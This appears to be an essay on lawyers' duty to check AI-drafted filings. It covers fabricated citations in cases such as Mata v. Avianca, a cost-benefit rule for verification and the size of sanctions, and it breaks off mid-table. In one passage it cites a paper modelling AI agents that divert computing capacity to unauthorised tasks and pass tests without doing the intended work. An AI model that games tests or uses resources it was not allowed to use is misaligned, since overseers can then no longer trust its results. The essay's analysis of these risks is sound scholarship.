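A federal magistrate judge in Delaware was more lenient in November 2026. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that three lawyers were found to have breached professional conduct rules over a brief with AI-invented authorities, but the judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, the local lawyer, said he had received the filing at the last minute but accepted responsibility for its errors. Cooper also read his briefs on the day of filing and expressed remorse, so the different outcomes probably had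 more to do with judges' discretion over penalties than with how careful the lawyers were.

If courts were lenient when a draft reached local counsel late, sending drafts at the last minute would reduce local counsel's responsibility and leave the court with fewer checks. Local counsel can insist on seeing a draft earlier or refuse to sign.

### An expert's declaration

Experts present a harder problem because a lawyer usually hires one for knowledge the lawyer lacks. An expert who signs a declaration swears to it, can face questions about it under oath, and has a professional reputation to protect. These are good reasons to rely on an expert's conclusions, but weaker reasons to rely on the footnotes, which a lawyer can look up as easily as anyone.

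In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), Minnesota was defending its law against election deepfakes. Its expert on misinformation, a Stanford professor, had used a chatbot to help draft his declaration, which cited two academic articles that did not exist. The judge accepted that the state's lawyers had not known this, but she excluded the declaration and would not let them file a corrected one. She also suggested that a reasonable inquiry may now include asking witnesses whether they used AI and how they checked the result. Asking takes little time and gives an honest expert a reason to recheck the citations.

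### A computer system that nobody would answer for

The closest precedent for relying on an AI system is *In re Taylor*, which the Third Circuit decided in 2011. Niles and Angela Taylor, a couple in bankruptcy, were in a dispute with the bank HSBC over their mortgage. HSBC believed their house was in a flood zone and had bought flood insurance, for which it charged them about $180 a month. The Taylors kept paying their ordinary instalments without the extra charge. HSBC recorded each one as a partial payment, so its records showed them falling further behind every month.

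HSBC dealt with its foreclosure law firms through NewTrak, a system run by an outside company, rather than speaking to them directly. NewTrak picked a firm and sent it the data that the system treated as relevant. For the Taylors, the firm received names, an address, a loan number and figures for payments and arrears, but nothing about the insurance dispute. Non-lawyers at the firm prepared a motion asking the bankruptcy court to let HSBC resume foreclosure. Lorraine Doyle, a lawyer with 27 years' experience, compared the motion with printouts from NewTrak and filed it.

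The motion claimed that the Taylors owed $4,367 for November to January. The real dispute was over three months of insurance, totalling at most $540. The motion also stated that they had little or no equity in the house, although NewTrak had supplied no information on this. Doyle admitted that the sentence was part of a standard form. The Taylors replied with copies of six cheques, four of which HSBC had already cashed. Instead of going back to her client, Doyle filed another paper vouching for figures that her own motion had contradicted. When the judge ordered the firm to get a payment history, its junior lawyer reported that he could not reach HSBC.

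The Third Circuit upheld sanctions against Doyle and the firm under the bankruptcy version of Rule 11. The court said that lawyers could hardly function if they had to investigate every fact a client gave them, and that it is usually reasonable to accept a plausible account that the client's records support. But a lawyer must first make a reasonable effort to find out what the client knows, and Doyle had accepted whatever the system sent. The court wrote that she had "essentially abdicated her professional judgment to a black box". She did not know where the data came from, could not compare it with the original documents and could not ask HSBC questions.

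The court objected to this database, though not to databases in general, because it let everyone involved disclaim responsibility. HSBC had handed the records to the outside company, which apparently regarded itself as a conduit, and the lawyers blamed the system. Someone has to answer for a false statement that reaches a judge this way, and the court held the lawyers who had certified the papers responsible.

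*Taylor* applies fairly directly to a lawyer who signs an AI system's draft. That lawyer has a weaker excuse for not looking up a cited case than Doyle had for not checking the payments, since Doyle needed HSBC's cooperation to find out the truth about them.

Lawyers have also argued that they used a reputable tool. LexisNexis, whose database of decisions lawyers had long trusted, launched Lexis+ AI in October 2023. In a press release that Rodriguez cites, it promised "Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations". In *Flowz Digital v. Dalal* (2025), using that product in good faith did not excuse a defective filing. Even a lawyer who expected accuracy because of the advertising can open a linked citation in a moment.

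Other lawyers have used one AI tool to check another. *It Will Be Your Name and License on the Line, Not Chatgpt's*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduces much of an April 2026 opinion by Judge Kai Scott in Pennsylvania. A lawyer named Rajan had cited invented authority again after paying a $2,500 penalty for doing so, which was a clear warning sign. He explained that he had checked the citations with "an AI-assisted legal research tool" and that the judge's standing order on AI did not clearly require a human to do the checking. He also blamed a deadline. Scott replied that he could have asked for more time, which the court would readily have granted, and fined him $5,000.

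### Treating an AI system like a junior associate

A lawyer might still defend her reliance on AI by comparing it with what partners do every day. The argument runs as follows:

1. A partner may ask a junior associate to research and draft a brief, and may sign it after a review that falls short of redoing the work.
2. This is reasonable because the associate is competent and the partner reviews the result.
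3. An AI system is at least as competent at research and drafting as a junior associate.
4. So a lawyer may sign an AI system's draft after the same kind of review.

Partners do sign briefs without reading every cited case, but that justifies less reliance than it seems to. A partner in Kansas who signed without any review paid $3,000, even though he had trusted someone far more senior than an associate. A careful partner who doesn't read the cited cases has usually made sure that the associate did. The associate can say that she opened every case, and the partner can ask her what one of them held. A chatbot's draft comes with no such assurance. Some research tools record which documents they retrieved, and that record is better evidence than the draft itself.

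The second premise leaves out much of what makes an associate trustworthy. She has a licence and may lose her career if she invents a case, so her partner has some reason to believe the cases are real before opening any of them. An AI system risks nothing by being wrong. As Judge Scott told Rajan, his own "name and license" were on the line and ChatGPT's were not.

This difference matters, but it isn't decisive. Lawyers may rely on witnesses to an accident, who have no licence either, and Seth filed invented cases despite having one. Accountability gives a signer one reason to trust a source, but a long record of accurate work could take its place.

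Associates also tend to show their doubts. An associate who can't find good authority writes a vague paragraph or asks the partner, so the partner knows where to look. Partners learn to review drafts by looking for these weak spots. This works badly on AI drafts, where an invented citation looks like a real one. Asking the system to mark uncertain points helps, but the marks come from the same process as the draft and may also be wrong.

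A partner's experience with an associate also carries over to new kinds of work. If the associate has opened every case for ten briefs on contract law, she will probably do the same for a brief on patents, because checking is her habit. An AI system's accuracy on well-known cases is poor evidence of its accuracy on a narrow point with few decisions, and one paragraph can involve both. The Kansas brief attributed a made-up quotation to *i4i v. Microsoft*, a well-known patent decision, and also relied on *Hockett v. City of Topeka*, which does not exist. A reviewer who looked up only the name *i4i* would have found a real case and might have trusted the rest.

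The third premise is probably true by now for a good deal of legal drafting. If so, it supports less checking, because how much a signer must check depends partly on how likely a check is to find something. But a partner with a competent associate still has to make sure that somebody has read the cases. A lawyer who supervised AI as she would a beginner would therefore check the citations, so the analogy gives little help to a lawyer who did not. *Formal Opinion 512* (2024), the American Bar Association's ethics guidance on generative AI, likewise treats these tools as something for lawyers to supervise.

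### Databases and calculators

A better objection is that people routinely rely on tools they never audit. A lawyer who adds up damages on a calculator does not redo the sum by hand. When she reads a decision in a commercial database, she does not compare it with the courthouse original. If those habits are reasonable, it seems arbitrary to demand that she check every line from an AI system, particularly one that makes fewer mistakes than she does.

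The objection is right that no principle requires a person to check every tool. Unlike a junior associate, a calculator has no licence and never hesitates, but people trust it because it follows a fixed procedure that millions of users have tested on the same kind of problem. Its record on past sums is therefore good evidence about the next one. A case-law database copies documents that exist independently of it. If it garbled an opinion, other readers would probably notice, and anyone could check it against the court's own copy.

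NewTrak was also a database, but trusting it was unreasonable because Doyle had no idea how its figures were produced and the Taylors' cheques contradicted them. Whether a signer may rely on a tool therefore depends on its record on the particular task, and on whether anything in the case at hand suggests that it has gone wrong.

On this view a signer can rely on some parts of an AI research product and not on others. When the product retrieves a decision and displays the court's text, it works as a database, and a lawyer may rely on that text as she would on any other copy. When it writes a sentence about what the decision held, the sentence is new, and no other user has tested it. Because both may appear on one screen, she can easily extend her trust in the database to the summary beside it.

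A signer could rely on an AI system as they would a calculator for a narrow task, such as confirming that a citation matches a real case, if enough people had measured its errors at that task and found very few. None of the decisions specifies an acceptable error rate. Calculators make so few errors that the question has not come up, and the lawyers who have come before judges over AI citations had not measured error rates.

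## The cost asymmetry and how much checking it justifies

Two careful judges can disagree about how many of the thirty cases the lawyer with the midnight deadline must read, partly because the courts' lists of factors don't show how to weigh one factor against another. The best-known method for weighing such factors comes from a case about a shipping accident. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* lay at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour and nobody aboard. After a tug's crew adjusted the barge's lines, it broke loose, struck another ship and sank. The federal appeals court in New York had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for leaving it unattended.

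In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Judge Learned Hand (1947) reasoned that a barge owner was careless if the burden of keeping someone aboard was smaller than the probability that the barge would break away multiplied by the injury it would then do. Lawyers write this as B < PL. The attendant had been ashore for 21 hours, the harbour was crowded, and Hand held that the owner should have had someone aboard during the working day.

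Courts do not apply Hand's formula under Rule 11, but the Seventh Circuit opinion behind the ruling on the unexamined pistol weighs nearly the same factors, except for the stakes.

### When a check pays

Hand's formula treats a precaution as something that works. A check can miss an error that is there, so a rule for checking also needs the catch rate. Let p be the probability that an item is wrong, H the harm if the error gets through, d the catch rate and c the cost of the check. If the signer files without checking, the expected harm is p × H. If the signer checks first, an error gets through only when the check misses it, so the expected harm falls to (1 − d) × p × H. The difference is what the check saves, and the check pays when

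d × p × H > c

Suppose a lawyer's time costs $300 an hour, so a two-minute citation lookup costs $10. Suppose also that one citation in a hundred is false, that a lookup finds 95% of the false ones, and that a false citation does $5,000 of harm if it reaches the court. The $5,000 is a guess, but it is close to the $4,837 that the plaintiffs' lawyer reported as the cost of answering the other side's false citations in *Yi-Sheng Fang, et al. v. Hechalou US LLC* (Central District of California, 2025). That covered about ten hours of lawyer and paralegal time.

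Suppose the brief also claims that no appeals court has ever rejected a certain argument. Checking this takes three hours of searching, which costs $900, and even a careful search finds only 80% of contrary decisions. The claim also has a one per cent chance of being false.

| Item | Cost of the check | Harm if an error gets through | Expected saving from the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One citation | $10 | $5,000 | $47.50 |
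| Three-hour claim on a side issue | $900 | $5,000 | $40 |
| Three-hour claim that decides a $500,000 case | $900 | $500,000 | $4,000 |

The expected benefit of the lookup is nearly five times its cost, and the lookup would remain worthwhile until fewer than about one citation in 475 was false. The lawyer therefore doesn't need a precise error rate to know that she should do it. The three-hour search is clearly worthwhile if the case depends on the claim, but not if the claim concerns a side issue.

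Checking can also be done in stages. Suppose the harm from the three-hour claim is $50,000, and the first half hour of searching, which costs $150, finds 40% of contrary decisions. That half hour saves $200 on average, which is more than it costs. The remaining two and a half hours cost $750 and save only another $200, so she should stop after the first half hour. Similarly, in the patent cases, the cost of the best check excused a signer only if they had tried the cheaper ones.

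An item isn't safe to file unchecked just because checking it costs too much. At these numbers, an unchecked citation carries an expected harm of $50. If it adds only $20 of value to the argument, deleting it is better than filing it unread. The lawyer can also weaken a claim she can't afford to confirm, for example by writing that she found no contrary decision in a short search.

The cost of a check should be based on the cheapest person competent to make it. Otherwise a partner who bills $1,500 an hour would have less duty to check than a beginner, because two minutes of the partner's time cost $50 and a lookup saves only $47.50. The partner should ask a paralegal to do the lookup.

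### What changes when output grows

Checking n citations saves n × d × p × H and costs n × c, so n cancels when the two are compared. Looking up thirty citations costs $300 and saves $1,425, while looking up 3,000 costs $30,000 and saves $142,500. The cost of writing the draft is not in the rule, so if AI cuts drafting time from three days to a minute without changing the error rate, each citation deserves as much checking as before. The Fifth Circuit reached the same result by different reasoning in *Thomas* when it required a separate inquiry for every paper.

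Cheap drafting does change which items get produced. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that the labour of producing a plausible scientific paper used to act as a rough filter on unreliable ones, and that AI has weakened this filter without making verification much cheaper. Legal briefs had a similar filter. A lawyer who had to find each case herself seldom looked for a citation worth only $20 to the argument, but an AI system adds ten of them at no extra cost. Each one still needs a $10 lookup, and some will not be worth looking up.

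The cancellation also assumes that checking one item neither uses up time needed for another nor reveals anything about it. This is often untrue, most obviously because time is limited. The lawyer with the midnight deadline has four hours. Lookups save the most per minute, so she should do all thirty first, which takes an hour. She can then read 18 cases at ten minutes each. Suppose reading a case finds 80% of misstatements, 3% of the cases contain one, and each does $5,000 of harm. Reading a case then saves $120 on average for $50 of her time, so the twelve she can't reach are also worth reading, and her lack of time doesn't reduce their risk. She should read the 18 that matter most and then cut some of the rest, ask for an extension or find help.

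*From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds this limit into a simulated firm whose employees supervise AI systems. The number of tasks attempted in a week is the smaller of what the AI system can produce and what the employee has time to review, so a faster system adds nothing once the employee has no review time left. Ma applies the same limit to science as a whole, where filtering works only while the effort of checking each paper, multiplied by the number of papers, stays within the community's capacity. But a signer, unlike a scientific community, controls how much there is to check. Courts have had to decide whether a lack of time can excuse inadequate checking by a firm that files thousands of lawsuits.

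When an error recurs across a batch, it can justify a check that would not be worthwhile for a single item. Suppose a firm sends 2,000 letters from one AI-drafted template, with a one per cent chance that the template misstates the law and $100 of harm for each letter that does. A three-hour check that costs $900 and catches 80% of such errors would prevent 80 cents of expected harm for a single letter, but $1,600 for the whole batch. Checking the same template again in the second letter would add almost nothing. Business Guides' ten accusations were a similar case, since they all came from one badly made list. How much a few checked items can show about the others is a sampling problem.

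Reviewers also tire. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of citations are false, and that a reviewer catches 95% of the false ones when checking 100 citations but only 60% when checking 300. On average, 0.05 false citations get through in the first case and 1.2 in the second, so tripling the volume lets through 24 times as many errors. Volume does seem to overwhelm real reviewers. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (Cao, 2026) cites a field report on 300 papers submitted to a major AI conference. At least 50 contained fabricated citations, and each of those had passed three to five expert reviewers. Fatigue may not be the whole explanation, because many reviewers probably never tried to check the references.

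Extra output may also be of lower quality. In *NOVA*, Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) analyse AI systems that generate candidate discoveries, check them and retrain on the ones that pass. As the easy discoveries run out, genuine ones become rarer among the candidates, and a checker with a fixed error rate starts to accept more bad results than good ones. Suppose a checker accepts every sound legal argument and 5% of unsound ones. If 100 of 1,000 AI-generated arguments are sound, it accepts 45 unsound ones, which are 31% of everything it accepts. If only 10 are sound, it accepts about 50 unsound ones, or 83%. A lawyer who asks for the best five arguments can therefore check them less closely than one who asks for every possible argument.

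Volume makes some checking cheaper as well. Suppose a firm can build a citation checker for $20,000 that cuts the cost of a lookup from $10 to 50 cents with no loss of accuracy. Building it saves money if the firm has more than about 2,100 citations to check. At 50 cents, a lookup is worth its cost even if only one citation in 9,500 is false. High volume can therefore justify more checking per item. Free lookup tools already exist for American case law, so small filers can get much of this benefit without building anything.

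### Who pays when a signer does not check

The calculation so far includes all the harm, whoever suffers it. Most of the harm from a false citation falls on people other than the signer, such as the opponent, whose lawyers look for a case that doesn't exist, and the judge's staff, who do the same. If the signer bears only a tenth of the $5,000, a $10 lookup saves the signer $4.75. A signer who considers only their own costs will skip the lookup, even though it prevents $47.50 of harm in total.

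Fee awards roughly show how much cost signers shift in this way. In *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research* (Eastern District of Oklahoma, 2025), four lawyers had to pay $6,000 in fines and $23,495.90 of the other side's fees. According to *The Essential Human Dimension in Legal Drafting*, an article about the order, their 11 AI-assisted pleadings contained 28 false or misleading citations, half of them to cases that do not exist. In *ByoPlanet v. Johansson*, a Florida lawyer who had used ChatGPT in eight related cases had to pay $85,567.75. According to *The $86,000 AI Sanction* (2026), by the software vendor NexLaw, he learned in April 2025 that his citations were false and then filed seven more papers with invented material, including his response to the judge's order to explain himself.

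If the *Mattox* pleadings had thirty citations each, looking up all 330 would have cost $3,300, a seventh of the fees. Reading every case would have cost $16,500, still less than the fees. This comparison relies on hindsight, since a lawyer whose citations are all correct spends the same money and saves nothing. The fees come to only $839 for each bad citation. If that were the whole harm and one citation in a hundred were false, a lookup would save about $8 on average and cost $10. At that error rate, routine lookups are justified only if we count other harms or make lookups cheaper.

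Fee awards leave out the court's own time, which was more than 130 hours for the magistrate and his staff in *Business Guides*. They also leave out opponents who never notice a false citation or never ask for payment. But they can include hours spent arguing about the sanctions, which a quick withdrawal would have avoided.

Sometimes the opponent receives no compensation. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal, 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated. WisBlawg (2025), a law library's blog, reports that the court imposed a $10,000 sanction but refused to award the opponents their fees because they had not alerted it to the fabrications. The refusal gives opponents a reason to check, but it also makes the amount a careless signer pays depend partly on how careful the other side is.

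Every reader who wants to rely on a document has to verify it again. Ma lists the work involved for a scientific paper: finding the main claims and the evidence for each, recovering unstated assumptions, checking that the evidence supports the claims, judging the methods, and keeping track of limitations. Much of this work is tracing whether the evidence supports the claims, because the links between them are hard to see in prose. An author who records those links does the work once and saves every reader effort.

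In a legal brief, this could mean attaching the supporting passage to each citation. If that takes the lawyer five minutes and saves eight for each of three readers (the opponent, the clerk and the judge), it saves 19 minutes overall. For science, Ma proposes a more elaborate "blueprint" that maps a paper's claims, evidence and assumptions as a graph. Nobody has yet tested whether blueprints save reviewers time, and Ma concedes that an adversary could generate a plausible but false one.

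### When unchecked delegation is rational

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models the careless signer's choice in a workplace. A worker can do a task alone, hand it to an AI system and accept the result, or hand it over and check the result. Checking harder finds more errors, with diminishing returns, and a worker who finds an error redoes the task. The worker weighs personal rewards against effort. The employer has more at stake in the result and bears only part of the burden of the worker's effort. In the basic version, the worker knows exactly how reliable the AI system is, so overconfidence doesn't affect the choice.

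In their numerical example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI system 65%. When a worker checks too badly for checking to be worthwhile, accepting the AI system's answer reduces the chance of success by ten points, which lowers the worker's payoff by 1.4 units and the employer's by 2.6. The worker therefore hands the task to the AI system whenever doing it would take more than 1.4 units of effort. The employer recovers only three-tenths of the effort saved, at most 1.5 units, which is always less than the 2.6 units lost.

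A better AI system can make this worker's results worse. If its success rate rises to 70%, the worker loses only 0.7 units by handing over the task. Workers who need between 0.7 and 1.4 units of effort to do the task used to do it themselves and now accept the AI system's answer, so their success rate falls from 75% to 70%. Workers who are good at checking gain from the same improvement. If lawyers respond in the same way, some who would always read an unreliable system's draft before filing it will file a fairly reliable system's draft unread.

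Workers in the model switch abruptly between doing all of the work themselves and handing it all to AI, because the payoff rises or falls in proportion to the share handed over. A slight difference in skill at checking can tip a worker from one to the other. When Huang and colleagues add a penalty for relying heavily on AI, the switch becomes gradual but the harmful delegation remains. Tight time limits make it worse, since some workers who would have done the task themselves no longer have time and accept the AI system's answer unchecked. The lawyer with the midnight deadline is in much the same position.

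Huang and colleagues also show how to fit the model to data, using one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 44.7% of cases. With AI help, the clinician matched them in 39.5% of cases and took about a third less time. The AI system alone matched them in 36.8%. From these figures they infer that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI system's errors. At that rate, the $10 lookup would save only about $4.65, less than it costs. Looking up a case is far easier than reading an X-ray, but the low catch rate is a reason not to assume that a person who looks at an output will notice its errors. Huang and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration and don't claim that it validates the model.

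One remedy in the model is to reward checking directly when the employer can observe it. In the model's example, a modest reward means that more workers check and fewer see their results get worse. Courts can do something similar by asking signers for a record of what they looked up.

### How large a fine has to be

A fine can also correct the incentive. Suppose courts discover a fraction q of the false statements that signers file, and the signer pays F for each one discovered. The signer then pays q × F per error on average, which equals the harm H when F = H / q. For an error that does $5,000 of harm, the fine should be $5,000 if courts discover every error, $10,000 if they discover half and $50,000 if they discover one in ten. If the signer already bears a share s of the harm, the fine should be only (1 − s) × H / q.

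Xu and colleagues prove a version of this result. In their model, an employee chooses how much effort to put into verification, which is costly but makes defective work less likely to go out. If the chance of an audit catching a defect, multiplied by the fine, equals the damage the defect does, the employee's total cost matches society's at every level of effort, so the effort that is best for the employee is also best for society. The proof assumes that the employee is indifferent to risk and able to pay the fine, that the chance of an audit catching a defect is fixed, and that effort affects nothing else of value.

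By this standard, a fee award alone is too small unless courts discover every error, because it only repays the opponent. The *Mattox* lawyers paid $29,495.90 in all. If the opponent's fees were the only harm, that sum would be large enough only if courts discovered at least about 80% of such filings, and nobody knows the actual share.

These sums make signers pay for all the harm they cause, even when they have checked properly. Rule 11 punishes only those who did not make a reasonable inquiry, so its fines only need to make checking cheaper than not checking. A lawyer who skips the lookups on a brief with thirty citations saves $300. If one citation in a hundred is false, the brief has a 26% chance of containing at least one. If courts discover one such brief in ten, a fine of about $11,500 is enough to make skipping the lookups cost more, on average, than it saves. If they discover four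 in ten, about $2,900 is enough.

On these assumptions, the $3,000 fines that several lawyers have received would deter only if courts discovered roughly 40% of bad briefs. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Tennessee, Kentucky, Ohio and Michigan, imposed heavier penalties in *Whiting v. City of Athens*. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) reports that the court fined two lawyers $15,000 each and made them pay the other side's full legal fees on appeal and double costs, for briefs with more than two dozen fake or misrepresented citations. The court did not expressly find that AI had produced them. Rule 11 limits a sanction to what will deter the signer and others in a similar position, which arguably allows a larger fine to make up for undiscovered errors.

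Other consequences are often worse than the fine. In the Supreme Court of Oklahoma's *State of Oklahoma ex rel. OBA v. Reeves* (2026), a lawyer faced discipline in Oklahoma after public reprimand or censure in Texas, Tennessee and Alabama, all because of one federal sanctions order over fabricated citations in two motions. Cao uses a rule much like the one above, in which checking is worthwhile when the ability to tell good work from bad, multiplied by the difference in value, exceeds the cost of inspection. He counts law among the fields where penalties are still severe enough to keep people checking. That may be true of most lawyers, but he infers it from the severity of the penalties and does not measure how many lawyers check. The argument is weaker for people who represent themselves, who account for most known cases and have no licence to lose.

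A large fine also has no effect on someone who will not or cannot pay it. Law360's *Byoplanet International, LLC v. Knecht* reports that two defendants went back to the judge in November 2025 because the lawyer had missed a 90-day deadline to pay them $36,663.

Heavy liability can discourage people from submitting good work as well as bad. Xu and colleagues simulated a week's output under different contracts, with the quality of the work fixed in advance. Employees who submitted everything sent out 38.3 correct pieces and 61.3 defective ones. When employees shared in the value of correct work and paid for defects, they submitted only work that seemed probably right after an imperfect inspection. Defective pieces fell to 2.9, but correct ones also fell, to 19.4. A lawyer facing a $50,000 penalty might likewise drop a sound but unusual argument that she couldn't fully confirm. The results depend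 on the assumed inspection signal and task values, so the exact trade-off would differ in a law firm.

AI systems playing employees were also told about fines of different sizes, but defects did not fall steadily as the stated fine rose. The simulated employees never paid any money, so this is weak evidence about how people would behave.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The rule for checking depends on the error rate, the chance that a check catches an error, and the harm an error would cause, and a signer rarely knows any of these well. This matters little for quick lookups, which are worth doing across a wide range of estimates. For a three-hour check, raising the estimated error rate from 1% to 5% can change whether the check is worth doing, and a signer who wants to finish has a motive to choose the lower number. A court would have to use the error rates known when the signer filed,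 or a careless signer could defend any omission with a favourable guess.

The rule also works badly for errors of omission. Finding a missing precedent means doing the research again, so the check takes nearly as much work as writing the brief without AI.

Some harms have no obvious price. A false citation in a criminal appeal, for example, may keep someone in prison. The rule also adds up gains and losses regardless of whose they are. In *Business Guides* it would count a dollar lost by the one-man firm the same as a dollar saved by the publisher that accused it. The judge who emphasised the harm to a tiny competitor was making a judgement about fairness, which the rule leaves out.

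Huang and colleagues study one worker who does one task and whose skill at checking never changes. But a lawyer who stops reading cases may lose the ability to spot a bad one, and a calculation about a single brief would leave out that loss. Cao raises a related worry that if AI does the beginners' work, fewer people will gain the experience that checking requires, and verification will become more expensive later.

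What is best for each firm separately may also not be best when all of them do it. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements paper, models firms whose AI agents divert computing capacity to unauthorised tasks, such as passing a test without doing the intended work. In the model, if every firm spends more on verification and keeps the same AI capacity, wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable, and part of the benefit disappears. A small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can leave people better off. Pinter's agents pursue goals of their own, which is a different problem from a draft with a false citation. But the distinction between adding verification and shifting resources to it also applies to a law firm, which can do more checking by hiring reviewers or by producing fewer drafts.

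## Fabricated citations and the demand that every one be checked

Confirming that a cited case exists takes two minutes, so it is worth doing even if only one citation in several hundred is false. Courts now demand this check for every citation, though for a different reason. Their demand began with a lawyer who looked up a case, could not find it, and vouched for it anyway.

### The invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca*

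Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case because it was filed too late. The Montreal Convention, the treaty on airline liability, gives passengers two years to sue. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused that deadline. He had always practised in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he took to be a "super search engine".

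In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Castel reconstructed the research from the chat history. Schwartz first told the chatbot to argue that bankruptcy suspends the time limit, and it did so without citing a case. He then asked for supporting case law, for specific holdings and for more cases, and each time it made some up. In every request he stated the answer he wanted, on a point that few real decisions address.

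Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing on 1 March, under penalty of perjury. LoDuca read it for style and grammar but did not open any of the cases or ask Schwartz about the research. Schwartz had confirmed two of the cases in his firm's database. He had also searched for *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* without finding it, although his testimony left unclear whether he did this before the March filing or only before he vouched for the case again in April. He remembered thinking, "Maybe it's unpublished." But its citation was to the *Federal Reporter*, a printed series of appeals court decisions, so the failed search should have made him strongly suspect that the case did not exist.

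On 15 March Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and listed seven of them. LoDuca forwarded their brief to Schwartz unread, and neither man withdrew any of the citations. Castel searched for the cases and could not find them either, so in April he ordered LoDuca to produce nine decisions. LoDuca got extra time by saying he was on holiday, though Schwartz was the one away. He then filed copies or excerpts of eight, six of them written by ChatGPT, and swore that he could not locate the ninth.

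Anyone who read the copies would have seen that something was wrong. The *Varghese* opinion starts as Susan Varghese's claim over a death and turns into Anish Varghese's complaint about an overbooked flight from Bangkok. Another invented opinion, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cites itself as precedent. Schwartz admitted the truth on 25 May, three weeks after Castel ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not be sanctioned.

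Castel imposed a single $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also made them write to Mata and to every judge ChatGPT had named as the author of an invented opinion. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, and he wrote that the record "would look quite different" if the lawyers had admitted what happened in March or April. Mata lost his case the same day. Rodriguez points out that the Second Circuit had never settled whether the Convention's time limit can be paused, so Mata's lawyers could have made a respectable argument from real cases.

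### How the demand hardened

*Mata* did not settle how much a lawyer must do to check a citation, because the lawyers in that case had done so little checking. The Second Circuit answered the question in *Park v. Kim* (2024). Attorney Jae Lee's reply brief cited only two decisions, and one of them did not exist. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Second Circuit Refers Lawyer for Disciplinary Proceedings Based on AI-Hallucinated Case* reproduces her explanation. She had searched at length for a case that would let a court assume that an injured worker with no income records earned the minimum wage. When she found none, she asked ChatGPT, which had earlier helped her find a key for some antique furniture.

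Lee's failed search was evidence that the case might be fake. If a chatbot's citations are real nine times in ten, and a long search finds a real case 80% of the time, then a search that finds nothing raises the chance that the case is fake from 10% to about 36%. Lee thought the legal point was uncontroversial, but according to Rodriguez, New York law requires injured people to prove lost earnings with reasonable certainty, so the invented case would have changed the law.

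The court held that lawyers must at least "read, and thereby confirm the existence and validity of," the authorities they rely on. It saw no other way to ensure that an argument had support in existing law, and added that no licensed lawyer needed a special AI rule to know this. It referred Lee to its disciplinary panel. By that standard, the lawyer with the midnight deadline has to read all thirty of her cases or cut the ones she doesn't have time to read.

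In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), made-up legal citations came close to working. Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, was handling a dispute over which documents the insurer could keep confidential, as special master, an outsider whom a court appoints for part of a case. According to his order, on the docket of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025), a lawyer for Lacey used several AI tools to produce an outline and sent it to lawyers at a second firm, K&L Gates, without mentioning AI. They built it into a ten-page brief that nobody checked. About nine of its 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cases did not exist.

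Wilner could not verify two of the authorities and emailed the lawyers. K&L Gates sent a new version of the brief that day, which omitted those two but kept about half a dozen other AI errors. The company in *Business Guides* made the same mistake. After three of its listings proved bad, it should have rechecked the other seven. Wilner thought the K&L Gates resubmission was perhaps the worst part of the affair. He struck the briefs, denied Lacey's request for documents and ordered the firms to pay $31,100.

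He also admitted that the brief had persuaded or at least intrigued him, until he looked up the decisions to learn more. He had come close to citing them in an order. Rodriguez describes a Georgia case, *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), in which a judge apparently did cite fake decisions. A wife asked to reopen her divorce because her husband had not properly notified her of it, and the trial judge refused. The husband's lawyer had drafted the order, which relied on cases that do not exist. On appeal the lawyer cited eleven more that were either invented or irrelevant, and the appeals court fined him $2,500.

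Two weeks after the *Lacey* order, a federal court in Florida stated the duty to check in its broadest form. midpage's *Versant Funding LLC v. Teras Breakbulk Ocean Navigation Enterprises LLC* (2025), a case summary, reports that an out-of-state lawyer had used AI for research and that neither he nor the local lawyer verified the one invented case it produced. They took two weeks to withdraw it. The court wrote that lawyers must "carefully check every case citation, fact, and argument" before filing anything. This adds little to *Park* on citations, but on facts it goes well beyond Rule 11, under which a lawyer may often accept a client's plausible account. Later courts have little reason to take the word "fact" literally, since the dispute concerned a single citation.

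By 2026 appeals courts were treating the duty to verify citations as settled. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit classed a brief full of fabricated quotations as an abuse of the judicial process, whether or not the quoted cases are real. Calvert reports that the Sixth Circuit, in *United States v. Farris*, described a duty to verify citations and propositions that applies whatever tools a lawyer uses, and listed six steps for lawyers who use AI. EDRM's *Hallucination or Old-Fashioned Error?* (2026) explains that the federal judge in *Quandel* did not need to find out whether AI was to blame, because the judge held that a lawyer who files wrong case names and false quotations has the same duty either way.

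The harshest ruling came in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* in February 2026. According to Ars Technica's *Lawyer sets new standard for abuse of AI; judge tosses case* (2026), Steven Feldman, a lawyer for one of the defendants, kept answering requests to correct his filings with documents that contained more fake citations. Judge Katherine Polk Failla entered judgment against his client without deciding the merits, so the client lost because of its lawyer's conduct. She was punishing repeated evasion, which is much more serious than a single bad citation.

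### Three checks at three prices

Checking a citation involves three tasks, though courts speak of it as one. Each task finds errors that the easier ones miss.

| Question | What the lawyer does | Rough time | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Matches the name, court, volume and page to a real decision | 2 minutes | A made-up quotation from a real case |
| Is the quotation exact? | Searches the decision for the quoted words | 1 minute more | A real sentence used for a point it doesn't support |
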